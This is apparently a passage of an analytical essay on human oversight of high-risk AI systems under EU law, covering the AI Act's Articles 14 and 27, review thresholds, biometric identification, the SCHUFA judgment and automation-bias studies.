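The easiest way to tell the terms apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if the decision is held until she acts, and at most on the loop if it takes effect anyway.

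Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The scale presents this as one more step in the machine's authority. Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because if the person doesn't respond, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

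A person who reads an output, finds nothing wrong and lets it through is in the loop if the output needs her approval to take effect, however routine that approval has become. If it doesn't need her approval, her decision not to intervene changes nothing about that output. Her vigilance still has value because she would have stopped a bad output, and Baum and Laux think that much of effective oversight consists of this vigilance. When she does intervene, she becomes a necessary cause of that result. In that one case she looks just like a person in the loop, and the difference shows only across all the decisions, most of which took effect without her.

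The answer also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes but chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Similarly, a benefits office might require a signature on refusals but pay successful applicants automatically. It could accurately say it has "a human in the loop" even if nobody had checked any of the payments, including those it might later demand back.

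### Three ways to be on the loop

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by timing. Oversight is *synchronous* when a person monitors the system as it operates and can intervene immediately. It is *asynchronous* when a person reviews the system's operation periodically, for example through daily logs or weekly audits, and corrects its future behaviour. In the third mode, *anticipatory* oversight, a person sets limits in advance.

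Oversight is synchronous if a human can still change the decision before it takes effect, however long after the system's output that is. Suppose the aid system rates applications all day on Monday, and an official reviews the whole batch on Tuesday morning before the letters go out at noon. Baum and Laux class this as synchronous "with latency", because she can still change any of the decisions. An auditor who reads the log ten minutes after a letter has gone out is overseeing asynchronously, because that decision has already taken effect.

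The official reviewing the batch is on the loop, as a switch, only if the letters leave at noon whether or not she has finished. If the office sends nothing until she releases the batch, she is a gate by Baum and Laux's own definition, because nothing takes effect without her. Their example, in which an organisation releases decisions "only after batch review", could describe either arrangement, and they do not address the difference.

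A larger gap concerns decisions reversed after they take effect, which none of the three modes quite covers. If an official withdraws Monday's refusal on Wednesday, her oversight isn't synchronous, because the refusal has already taken effect. But asynchronous oversight, as Baum and Laux describe it, improves future decisions and leaves past ones unchanged. Laux's 2023 taxonomy dealt with such reversals better, because its category of later reviews and audits, called "second-degree" oversight, also included appeals and the reversal of single decisions.

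In 2023, Laux considered it an open question whether Article 14 covered second-degree oversight. Parliament had proposed that the design of a high-risk system must allow "thorough investigation after an incident", which would have brought at least some later review into the article. The final text omits these words, but this is weak evidence that Article 14 excludes later review, since the Act deals with record-keeping separately in Article 12 and lawmakers may have thought the addition unnecessary.

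### Four ways to run the aid system

The same software could support very different kinds of oversight, depending on how the benefits office uses it.

| Set-up | What happens if the official does nothing | Position in Baum and Laux's taxonomy | Can an official stop a particular refusal before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker signs each decision | The refusal waits | In the loop | Yes |
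| Caseworkers have 24 hours to veto a refusal | The refusal goes out after 24 hours | On the loop, synchronous | Yes, within the 24 hours |
| An auditor reviews the week's decisions | The refusal has already gone out | On the loop, asynchronous | No |
| Managers set limits in advance | The refusal goes out if it is within the limits | On the loop, anticipatory | No, but the limits can block whole types of refusal |

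Suppose the system proposes 200 refusals a day and the office has two caseworkers, each with seven hours for reading files. If they have to sign every decision, they have about four minutes for each. Under the veto window, they could use the same fourteen hours to spend twenty minutes on each of the forty most doubtful files and let the other 160 go out unread. This could well catch more mistakes, provided they can tell which files are doubtful. If they can't, a wrong refusal among the 160 gets no human attention.

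The two set-ups also fail in different ways. If both caseworkers are ill on Tuesday, the signature rule produces a backlog. No wrong refusal goes out, but people who are entitled to aid wait longer for it if their applications need a signature too. Under the veto window, all of Tuesday's refusals could go out without anyone looking at them. The office could have the system hold any refusal whose file nobody has opened, but then someone would have to open every file before the refusal goes out, much like under the signature rule.

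The weekly audit can find patterns that a caseworker reviewing a single file would miss, such as the system counting a disability payment as salary. By Friday, however, that mistake may have affected as many as 1,000 refusals. The auditor can have the fault corrected before Monday, but this does not help the families already refused unless the office also reopens their cases.

Limits set in advance can require a person to review certain cases. The managers might decide that the system may never refuse a household with children and must send those applications to a caseworker. The caseworker is then in the loop for these families because of a choice her managers made months earlier. Most offices would probably combine several of the four set-ups, which is one reason a single label for the whole system is so uninformative.

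### Is legal oversight always on the loop?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They infer that an overseer, in that capacity, is always on the loop. She must be able to intervene without taking part in every decision. They regard someone who must take part in every decision as a component of the process rather than its supervisor.

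A caseworker who has to click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without reading it, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the decisions. The EDPS similarly concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Baum and Laux add that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than the human involvement that EU data protection law appears to require for some automated decisions.

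But as a description of Article 14, the claim conflicts with the article's wording. The warning about automation bias in paragraph 4(b) refers to "decisions to be taken by natural persons". A person who takes the decision is in the loop, because there is no decision without her. Paragraph 5 conflicts with the claim even more clearly. Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, and the paragraph treats their confirmation as something that the oversight measures must ensure. In 2023 Laux himself counted doctors and judges who decide with the help of AI as "first-degree" overseers.

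Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles. A driver may be in the loop for navigation, because she has to choose the destination, and on the loop for the automated driving, because she has to be ready to take over if it fails. The reply works well for paragraph 4(b). A caseworker who decides on each application can also watch for signs that the recommendations have gone wrong, such as a sudden run of refusals from one district, and report the problem or stop using the system.

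It works less well for paragraph 5, where the confirmation itself is the safeguard. Baum and Laux could reply that the two people are outside the process that produces the match and are gates only for the action that follows. That is coherent, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because one can turn almost any gate into a switch by defining the process more narrowly. They also say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. Their taxonomy is best read as a distinction between two jobs, deciding and supervising, both of which the Act sometimes counts as oversight. A provider should not conclude from it that prior approval falls outside Article 14, or assume that a required signature is enough.

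Baum and Laux acknowledge a drawback to holding both jobs. Someone who helps produce the decisions knows the system well but may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Someone who only supervises can lose that distance too. They describe an intensive-care doctor who oversees an early-warning system and has gradually learned to see danger in patients the way the system does. She can still override it, but her judgement is no longer a fully independent check. A caseworker who has read thousands of risk scores might develop the same blind spots.

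As remedies, they suggest showing the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark and giving part of the supervision to someone else.

### Layers of oversight

Spreading supervision over several people is central to the framework that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed after a 2025 research seminar. Baum and Laux are both among the co-authors, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation. The framework separates the task, which includes the AI system and anyone who works with it, from the oversight of that task. It then divides oversight into at least three layers, with examples from hospitals:

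- **Real-time oversight** concerns single outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a particular patient.
- **Systemic oversight** concerns how the system performs over many cases. A system designer notices that its accuracy is drifting and eventually retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

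Task and oversight are harder to separate than this suggests. In a longer example, about software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, Gaube and colleagues treat the radiologists who use it as part of the task, and the senior radiologist who audits their decisions as part of the oversight. Yet their example of real-time oversight is the radiologist who corrects a report. This is the double-role problem again, and the senior radiologist's audit partly solves it because she did not make the diagnosis she is checking.

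Gaube and colleagues also set a different deadline for real-time oversight. It has to come before harm or a breach of the rules, whereas Baum and Laux require a synchronous intervention to come before the output takes effect. If the official who withdraws Monday's refusal on Wednesday monitors the system continuously, she is too late under Baum and Laux's test but may still be in time under Gaube and colleagues' test, unless the refusal was discriminatory.

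The systemic and compliance layers mainly protect people the system will assess later. An analyst at the benefits office might compare refusal rates across districts every month, find an unexplained gap in March and persuade managers to change a threshold. The change would help applicants in April, but a family wrongly refused in February would still need someone with the authority to reopen its case.

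## Do settings and approvals made before use count as human oversight?

Under the combined-measures reading of Article 14, a provider may lawfully sell an automatic insulin pump even if nobody can stop a particular dose, as long as something else reduces the danger early enough. That safeguard is usually a decision made in advance. For example, a doctor may cap the dose, or the managers of a benefits office may decide which applications a caseworker must read, or whether to use a system at all. Such decisions can count as oversight measures, but they rarely make oversight effective unless somebody also monitors their results and can change them.

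### Limits that the system cannot override

The simplest advance measure is an operating limit. Suppose a doctor caps any single dose of insulin at 5 units. The pump could still deliver 5 units every ten minutes, so the doctor also needs to limit the total over several hours. A limit can also fail if it depends on faulty data. In AESIA's example, a fault distorts the pump's blood readings. A rule that blocks insulin when the reading is low would then fail, but a cap in units would still work.

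A benefits office can limit the number of outputs as well as their content. If its aid system normally refuses about 40 people a day, the office could have the system stop sending refusals after 60 in a day and alert a manager. This would limit the harm from a fault that suddenly made hundreds of people look ineligible, though it wouldn't identify which refusals were wrong.

Article 14(3), in the text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to identify an oversight measure before it sells the system or puts it into service, whether the provider builds the measure in or leaves it for the deployer to implement. A software company that wants to rely on a daily limit therefore has to plan for one, even if the benefits office later picks the number.

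The paragraph doesn't mention limits, and a provider can also build in a stop button. *Recital 73* offers the best textual evidence that a limit set in advance is an oversight measure, because it calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override. But the same sentence also calls for a system that responds to its human operator and for competent overseers, so the lawmakers evidently expected limits to be combined with oversight by people.

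### What Article 9 adds

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. Under the law as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A pump manufacturer would therefore struggle to justify leaving out a feasible dose cap by arguing that patients will be alert.

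The provider must also review this work regularly and take account of data it gathers once the system is on the market, so limits can change after the sale under Article 9. A European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to supply more detail. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

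Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. These are pass marks for the whole system, such as rating no more than 2% of eligible applicants as ineligible. A system that passes may still need a rule for deciding which applications a person should read.

### Thresholds that send cases to a person

Suppose an aid system estimates the probability, *p*, that an applicant is ineligible. The office can let the system grant some applications and refuse others automatically, and send the rest to a caseworker. To choose the values of *p* that separate these three groups, the managers assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to each review. The penalty is 1 for a wrongful grant and 0.3 for a review. It is 9 for a wrongful refusal, because the applicant may be unable to pay the rent. For now, we assume the caseworker always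 decides correctly.

An automatic grant is a mistake only if the applicant is ineligible, so its expected cost is *p*. An automatic refusal is a mistake only if the applicant is eligible, so its expected cost is 9(1 − *p*). Review costs less than an automatic grant when *p* is above 0.30, and less than an automatic refusal when 9(1 − *p*) is above 0.3, which is when *p* is below about 0.967. If *p* is between those two values, the application should go to a caseworker.

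The table shows the expected costs for five applicants and what happens if the managers decide that a wrongful refusal costs 90. A review costs 0.30 in every row.

| Probability of ineligibility | Automatic grant | Automatic refusal, at a cost of 9 | Cheapest option | Automatic refusal, at a cost of 90 | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | Grant | 81.00 | Grant |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | Review | 45.00 | Review |
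| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Review | 9.00 | Review |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | Refuse | 1.80 | Review |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.009 | Refuse | 0.09 | Refuse |

With the higher weight on wrongful refusals, the upper threshold rises to about 0.997, so the system could refuse people automatically only if it was more than 99.7% certain. Few assessments of income and household circumstances are likely to be that certain, so almost every refusal would go to a person. An office that takes wrongful refusals seriously enough would therefore have something close to prior approval for refusals, while still granting the clearest applications automatically.

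Review also has to cost less than it saves. With the original costs, a perfect review can save at most 0.90, which is what either automatic option would cost at *p* = 0.90. If each review cost more than that, no application would be worth sending to a caseworker.

The figures 9 and 90 reflect judgements about how bad it is to refuse someone entitled to aid. Whoever chooses between them largely determines how many refusals a person will read, so setting a threshold is more than a technical adjustment.

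Many lawyers would be uneasy about pricing rights in this way. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that avoids it. Researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Low risks to other rights therefore cannot offset a serious risk of discrimination. The method appears to come from Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), ethics advice that the Commission published but marked as not official EU guidance.

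This doesn't rule out the threshold calculation, which weighs wrongful refusals against public money, not one right against another. But it suggests that the office could first decide which refusals the system must never send by itself, including any that data protection law forbids, and use the calculation only for the rest.

### When the caseworker or the probabilities are wrong

Caseworkers make mistakes. Suppose a caseworker wrongly decides one in ten applications from eligible people and one in ten from ineligible people. If a wrongful refusal costs 9, her mistakes add 0.1*p* for wrongful grants and 0.9(1 − *p*) for wrongful refusals, and the cost of a review becomes 1.2 − 0.8*p*. Review is now the option with the lowest cost only when *p* is between about 0.67 and 0.95.

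The lower threshold has risen from 0.30 to 0.67. An applicant with a *p* of 0.4 is probably eligible. An automatic grant would give her the aid, but this caseworker would wrongly refuse one in ten eligible people in her position. More human review can therefore cause more wrongful refusals, the harm the office most wants to avoid.

Automation bias makes review even less useful. If a caseworker follows every recommendation to refuse, review adds 0.3 to the cost of an automatic refusal and corrects no errors. The caseworkers' error rate can also depend on the thresholds. If managers set them to send more applications for review without hiring more caseworkers, each caseworker has less time per file and will probably make more mistakes.

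The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 98 of every 100 applicants the system rates at 0.98 are ineligible. Suppose only 90 are. The managers expect an average loss of 0.18 per automatic refusal in this group, but the actual average is 0.90, three times the loss from an accurate review. Out of 1,000 such applicants, the system wrongly refuses 100 instead of 20.

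A system can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated for a particular group. Suppose it gives 1,000 applicants a 0.98 probability of being ineligible, and 20 of them turn out to be eligible, as predicted. If 100 of the 1,000 receive a disability payment, and 11 of those 100 are eligible compared with 9 of the other 900, the system wrongly refuses 11% of the first group and 1% of the second. The true probability of ineligibility for applicants with a disability payment is 0.89, which is well inside the range for review, but the system refuses them automatically because it rates them at 0.98.

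No caseworker reads these files, so the office may never notice. The obvious remedy is to have caseworkers review a random sample of the automatic refusals and some of the automatic grants, and to move the thresholds if the results are bad.

### Approval of deployment and Article 27

Managers have the most control when they decide whether to use a system. Article 14 does not require a formal approval of deployment, but Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying a high-risk system listed in Annex III (European Commission, *Article 27*). The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

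The benefits office would have to carry out this assessment, but a hospital would not need one for the insulin pump, because the pump is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III.

In the assessment, the office describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long, whom the system may affect and what could go wrong. Point (e) requires the office to describe how it will implement human oversight measures, following the provider's instructions. Point (f) covers what the office will do if the risks materialise.

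The Commission's AI Office published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so the part on oversight corresponds to point (e), the description of how the deployer puts the oversight measures into practice. The AI Office is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

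Once the template is final, deployers will have to complete it and send it to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Deployers may already have done some of the work, since *Article 27*, an online guide to the provision, includes wording that lets them cross-refer to their data protection assessments.

Article 27 requires the office to notify the authority but not to wait for an answer before switching the system on, so the only approval is the office's own. The office also decides whether anything has changed enough to require an update.

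Point (e) is also weak because it requires a description but no evidence. An office could truthfully write that caseworkers read every application between 0.30 and 0.967 without knowing whether they catch the errors. The description would be far more useful if it included the costs behind the thresholds, the time available for each file and the caseworkers' measured error rate. Article 27 does not prevent an office from including them.

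The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) recommended that the Commission stress that the main purpose of these assessments is to prevent rights violations. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or ask for help. If prevention is the purpose, the assessment has to be able to end in a decision not to deploy, which may be hard for an office that has already signed the contract and announced the launch date.

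### Emergency braking

For some systems, people can oversee individual outputs only through choices made in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for a person to correct. A hard stop from 50 km/h takes about two seconds, and a driver would need much of that time to realise that the braking was a mistake. Asking the driver to approve the braking first would defeat its purpose.

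A person can still adjust how sensitive the system is or how close an obstacle must be before the car brakes, perhaps within a range set by law. As with the aid thresholds, the choice is between two kinds of mistake. A car that brakes too readily may cause the car behind to run into it, and one that brakes too late may hit a pedestrian. (The example is only an analogy for Article 14, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate EU vehicle law.)

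Baum and Laux regard setting limits on a system as a different kind of control from reviewing its decisions. The person setting the limits must judge whether they adequately constrain the decisions open to the system, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. Engineers who study recordings of false stops and then change the trigger distance have real influence over the braking, although they never control an individual stop.

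### Is this oversight or just design?

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. A trigger distance that an engineer chose two years before the first sale looks like part of the design rather than oversight. Almost everything a developer does restricts what the system will do later. If all of that counted as oversight, any provider that designed its system carefully would also have overseen it, and Article 14 would add very little to Article 9.

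Baum and Laux reply that an advance choice is more than design only if it meets several conditions. It must govern a live decision process, between the system's first deployment and its retirement. It must be aimed at a specific deployment, not at the system's behaviour in general. Most importantly, people must be able to inspect what the system does and revise the choice accordingly during the system's life.

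On this test, a maximum dose built permanently into every pump's hardware is a design feature, even if it saves lives. A cap that a doctor sets for one patient and checks against the pump's records each month is anticipatory oversight. The benefits office's thresholds also count as anticipatory oversight if someone examines the results and has the authority to change the thresholds.

A setting that people could revise but never do is harder to classify. Suppose the managers choose their thresholds in January and give nobody the job of checking them. The thresholds can still be revised, but Baum and Laux count such a choice as human oversight only if it also fits their general definition, which requires an overseer who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene. Managers who have arranged no monitoring don't meet that requirement.

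The test also doesn't specify how often someone must check the system. An office that checks its thresholds yearly could pass as easily as one that checks them weekly, though at 200 refusals a day a fault could affect about 50,000 people between yearly checks. The required frequency should depend on how quickly harm can build up.

The test is narrower than the Act in one respect. Recital 73 requires only that the system cannot override a built-in limit, so a limit can be an oversight measure even if nobody can change it. This difference has little practical effect because, even if the permanent maximum dose counts as an oversight measure, it may not be enough. Article 14(4) still requires that people can monitor the system and intervene, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

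Baum and Laux's reply is persuasive because it accounts for the words "in use". People may make the choice beforehand, but they have to check and revise it while the system is running. A court could still decide that Article 14(1) requires more, such as a person who can act on the running system at any time.

### Green's case for justifying systems before use

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, would put much more weight on the decision to deploy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also make flawed systems look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. An earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, which Baum and Laux cite, showed that giving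 people algorithmic risk assessments can make their decisions worse and less fair.

Green proposes institutional oversight in place of this reliance on individuals. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval of that justification. Article 27 also makes deployers look at a system before use, but it demands neither the evidence nor the public approval. (Canada's federal government goes further than the EU in one way, by linking specific oversight duties to the result of an impact assessment.)

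The benefits office could produce the evidence fairly cheaply by giving caseworkers 500 old files with known correct answers, attaching the system's ratings, and counting the caseworkers' mistakes. If they got one in ten wrong, managers would learn before launch that the office should review applications rated between 0.67 and 0.95, rather than between 0.30 and 0.967.

Later researchers accept much of Green's critique of human oversight but try to fix it. Laux, in a 2023 article, also assumes that human overseers are unreliable, and draws on democratic theory for principles that help institutions plan for their failures. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can fail easily, introduce new biases and create an illusion of control, and they cite Green for the point that it may sometimes be humanly impossible. They propose layered oversight within a larger system for managing risk.

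One good reason not to rely on approval alone is that people who approve an aid system cannot foresee every fault that a later software update will introduce. But Green would also keep individual oversight, provided agencies show that it works before they depend on it. His position is therefore closer to the later ones than it first appears.

Green and Gaube and colleagues differ most when a trial shows that a benefits office's caseworkers miss most of the system's errors and nobody can find a way to improve the result. Under Green's approach, the office could not justify the system in that form. Gaube and colleagues list what to do when effective oversight is impossible as an open question. Green's answer seems right for the benefits office, because caseworkers can keep deciding applications without the system. It is harder to accept for an insulin pump, since a patient without one may have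 to calculate doses by hand and will make mistakes too.

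## When does EU law require a person to approve an output before it takes effect?

For most high-risk AI systems, Article 14 lets the provider and the deployer decide whether a person must approve each output before it takes effect. EU law restricts that choice for a few kinds of output, such as a face match or the closure of a courier's account. Some of the restrictions require a person to check the output itself, while others require only that someone approve the use of the system.

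### Two people and one face match

Remote biometric identification usually means comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, bars the deployer from acting on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a football club is allowed to use such a system to keep out banned fans. A steward cannot turn a man away on the system's match alone. Two trained people must first compare the images and confirm the match, and if only one is available, the club has to let the man in or make him wait. Recital 73 makes the rule somewhat easier to follow. The two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and recording both checks in the system's logs can be enough.

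How much the second check helps depends on whether the employees judge each match "separately". If each employee confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false matches get past both. If the second employee sees the first one's approval and always agrees, 10% get through, as they would with a single check. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because two people looking at the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake. The second check also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each employee independently rejects 5% of them, the club loses almost 10%.

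The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force can't decide this for itself. But a false match can do far more damage in these fields than at a stadium gate because it can lead to an arrest, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

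### Authorising a search

Two other provisions of the AI Act apply specifically to the police and set deadlines in hours. Both require a judge or another authority to approve the use of the system, usually before it has produced any match to check.

| | Article 5(3) | Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Use covered | Live identification in publicly accessible places | Identification from recorded material, in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person |
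| Who authorises it | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority | A judicial authority, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| Normal deadline | Before use | Request before use, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
| Exception | In justified urgency, police may start first and must request authorisation within 24 hours | None needed for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
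| If the authority refuses | Police must stop at once and delete the data | Police must stop at once and delete the linked personal data |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes the wording of Article 5(3), and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives that of Article 26(10). According to the summary at the top of the Commission's page, police must obtain authorisation within 48 hours, but the article requires them only to request it by then. The 24-hour limit in Article 5(3) also applies to the request. Neither paragraph sets a deadline for the authority to answer. If police start searching recorded footage on Friday evening, request authorisation on Sunday and are refused on Tuesday, the search may have run for four days.

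The exception in Article 26(10) is also broader than it may seem. Police need authorisation to search a month of station footage for a suspect they have already named, but they may not need it to have the system suggest a name for an unknown robber from a picture. The second search seems more likely to bring an innocent stranger to their attention, because only the resemblance connects that person to the crime.

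The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for an "express and specific" authorisation of each live use, so a judge cannot approve a camera network for the year. She decides whether a search is justified, but she can't verify a match at that point because the system may not produce one until hours later. Her decision is anticipatory oversight of one search, and someone else still has to look at the result.

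If national law has removed the two-person check for the police, the one remaining safeguard concerning the result is Article 26(10), which bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output. Recital 35, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, extends this to live identification. The rule doesn't specify what else the police need. A phone record placing the suspect at the scene would clearly count, but it is less clear whether an officer's quick look at the two photographs would.

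### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The word "solely" has also caused difficulty in data protection law for years. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of social aid clearly has such effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has a right to human intervention afterwards.

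Outside the exceptions, a person has to take part in the decision before it affects anyone. If a machine alone issues a refusal, having an official review it a week later does not meet this requirement. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

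The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

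The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, the applicant could have asked only the bank to explain the logic behind it, and the bank didn't know that logic. SCHUFA did, but would not have had to explain it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, so it protects people without their having to object.

The *SCHUFA* judgment affects the timing of oversight by moving the decision to an earlier point. Suppose a benefits office buys its ratings from an outside company, and its caseworkers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants whom the company rates as ineligible. Under *SCHUFA*, the decision may already have happened when the company produced the rating, even though the caseworkers appear to give prior approval by acting before any letter goes out.

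The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and a percentage would be a poor test. Caseworkers might agree with 98 of 100 ratings because they read each file and the ratings were right, or because they never opened the files. The office could tell which by checking what its caseworkers do when a rating is wrong.

### Will the data reform change Article 22?

A pending reform of EU data law, also called a digital omnibus but separate from the AI amendments, could loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to replace the general ban with a rule that makes automated decisions easier. The proposal kept the same three grounds for automation. Its main practical change was to let a company claim that automation is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision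 instead. A lender with plenty of staff could then argue more easily that it needed to automate refusals.

The change has met resistance. The EU Council presidency's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and member states were due to examine it a week later. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the first compromise draft appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. A compromise draft binds neither the Council nor Parliament. Until both adopt a reform, the present prohibition and the *SCHUFA* judgment continue to apply.

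### Closing a courier's account

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery services. Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision of equivalent detriment. It protects self-employed couriers as well as employees, and it has no exception for consent or urgency. If the software flags a possible theft of a courier's login at two in the morning, a person must still decide whether to suspend the account.

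For other decisions, the directive relies more on explanation and review afterwards. A courier can ask the platform to explain any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to review it. Suppose the system refuses payment for a food delivery that it classifies as late. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the refusal takes effect, but the directive does not list refusal of payment among the decisions that a person must always take. A large enough loss of pay could still count as "equivalent detriment", and Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply.

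The platform's deadline for answering a request for later review can fall after its deadline for correcting the decision. It must reply within two weeks of receiving the request, but it must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of adopting that decision. If the courier asks for a review 10 days after the decision, the platform may reply as late as day 24, although it should have corrected any infringement by day 14. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer compensation.

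Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. Couriers need these laws because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The employment lawyers Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, expected the stricter rules on automated systems to be challenging in some member states.

The directive is also evidence of how to read Article 14. The EU adopted both laws in 2024, and software that decides on the termination of work contracts is generally high-risk under the AI Act. The directive requires in one sentence that a human take certain decisions, so the lawmakers evidently knew how to write such a rule. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for high-risk systems in general, which supports the view that it contains no general duty of prior approval.

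### Does prior approval catch errors?

All these rules depend on the person noticing when an output is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this for discriminatory outputs in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It ran the experiment in summer 2023 and published the full report in January 2025.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured whether they repaid money lent to them. They then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. Professionals then each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the chosen person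 performed well. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that following the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. A person made every choice, so a rule requiring a person to make the final decision would not have prevented these biases.

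Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute the result to automation bias. People followed the advice fairly rarely, choosing the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time even when it rated that applicant clearly higher. Most would have earned more by always following it. The advice still shifted their choices on average, but they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that organisations need a wider system of checks on both the AI and the people using it.

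The choices were between strangers in a paid game, so real hiring managers might behave differently. The experiment also provides little evidence about errors on tasks that have a correct answer. The best-known study of those errors is older, from May 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

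| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

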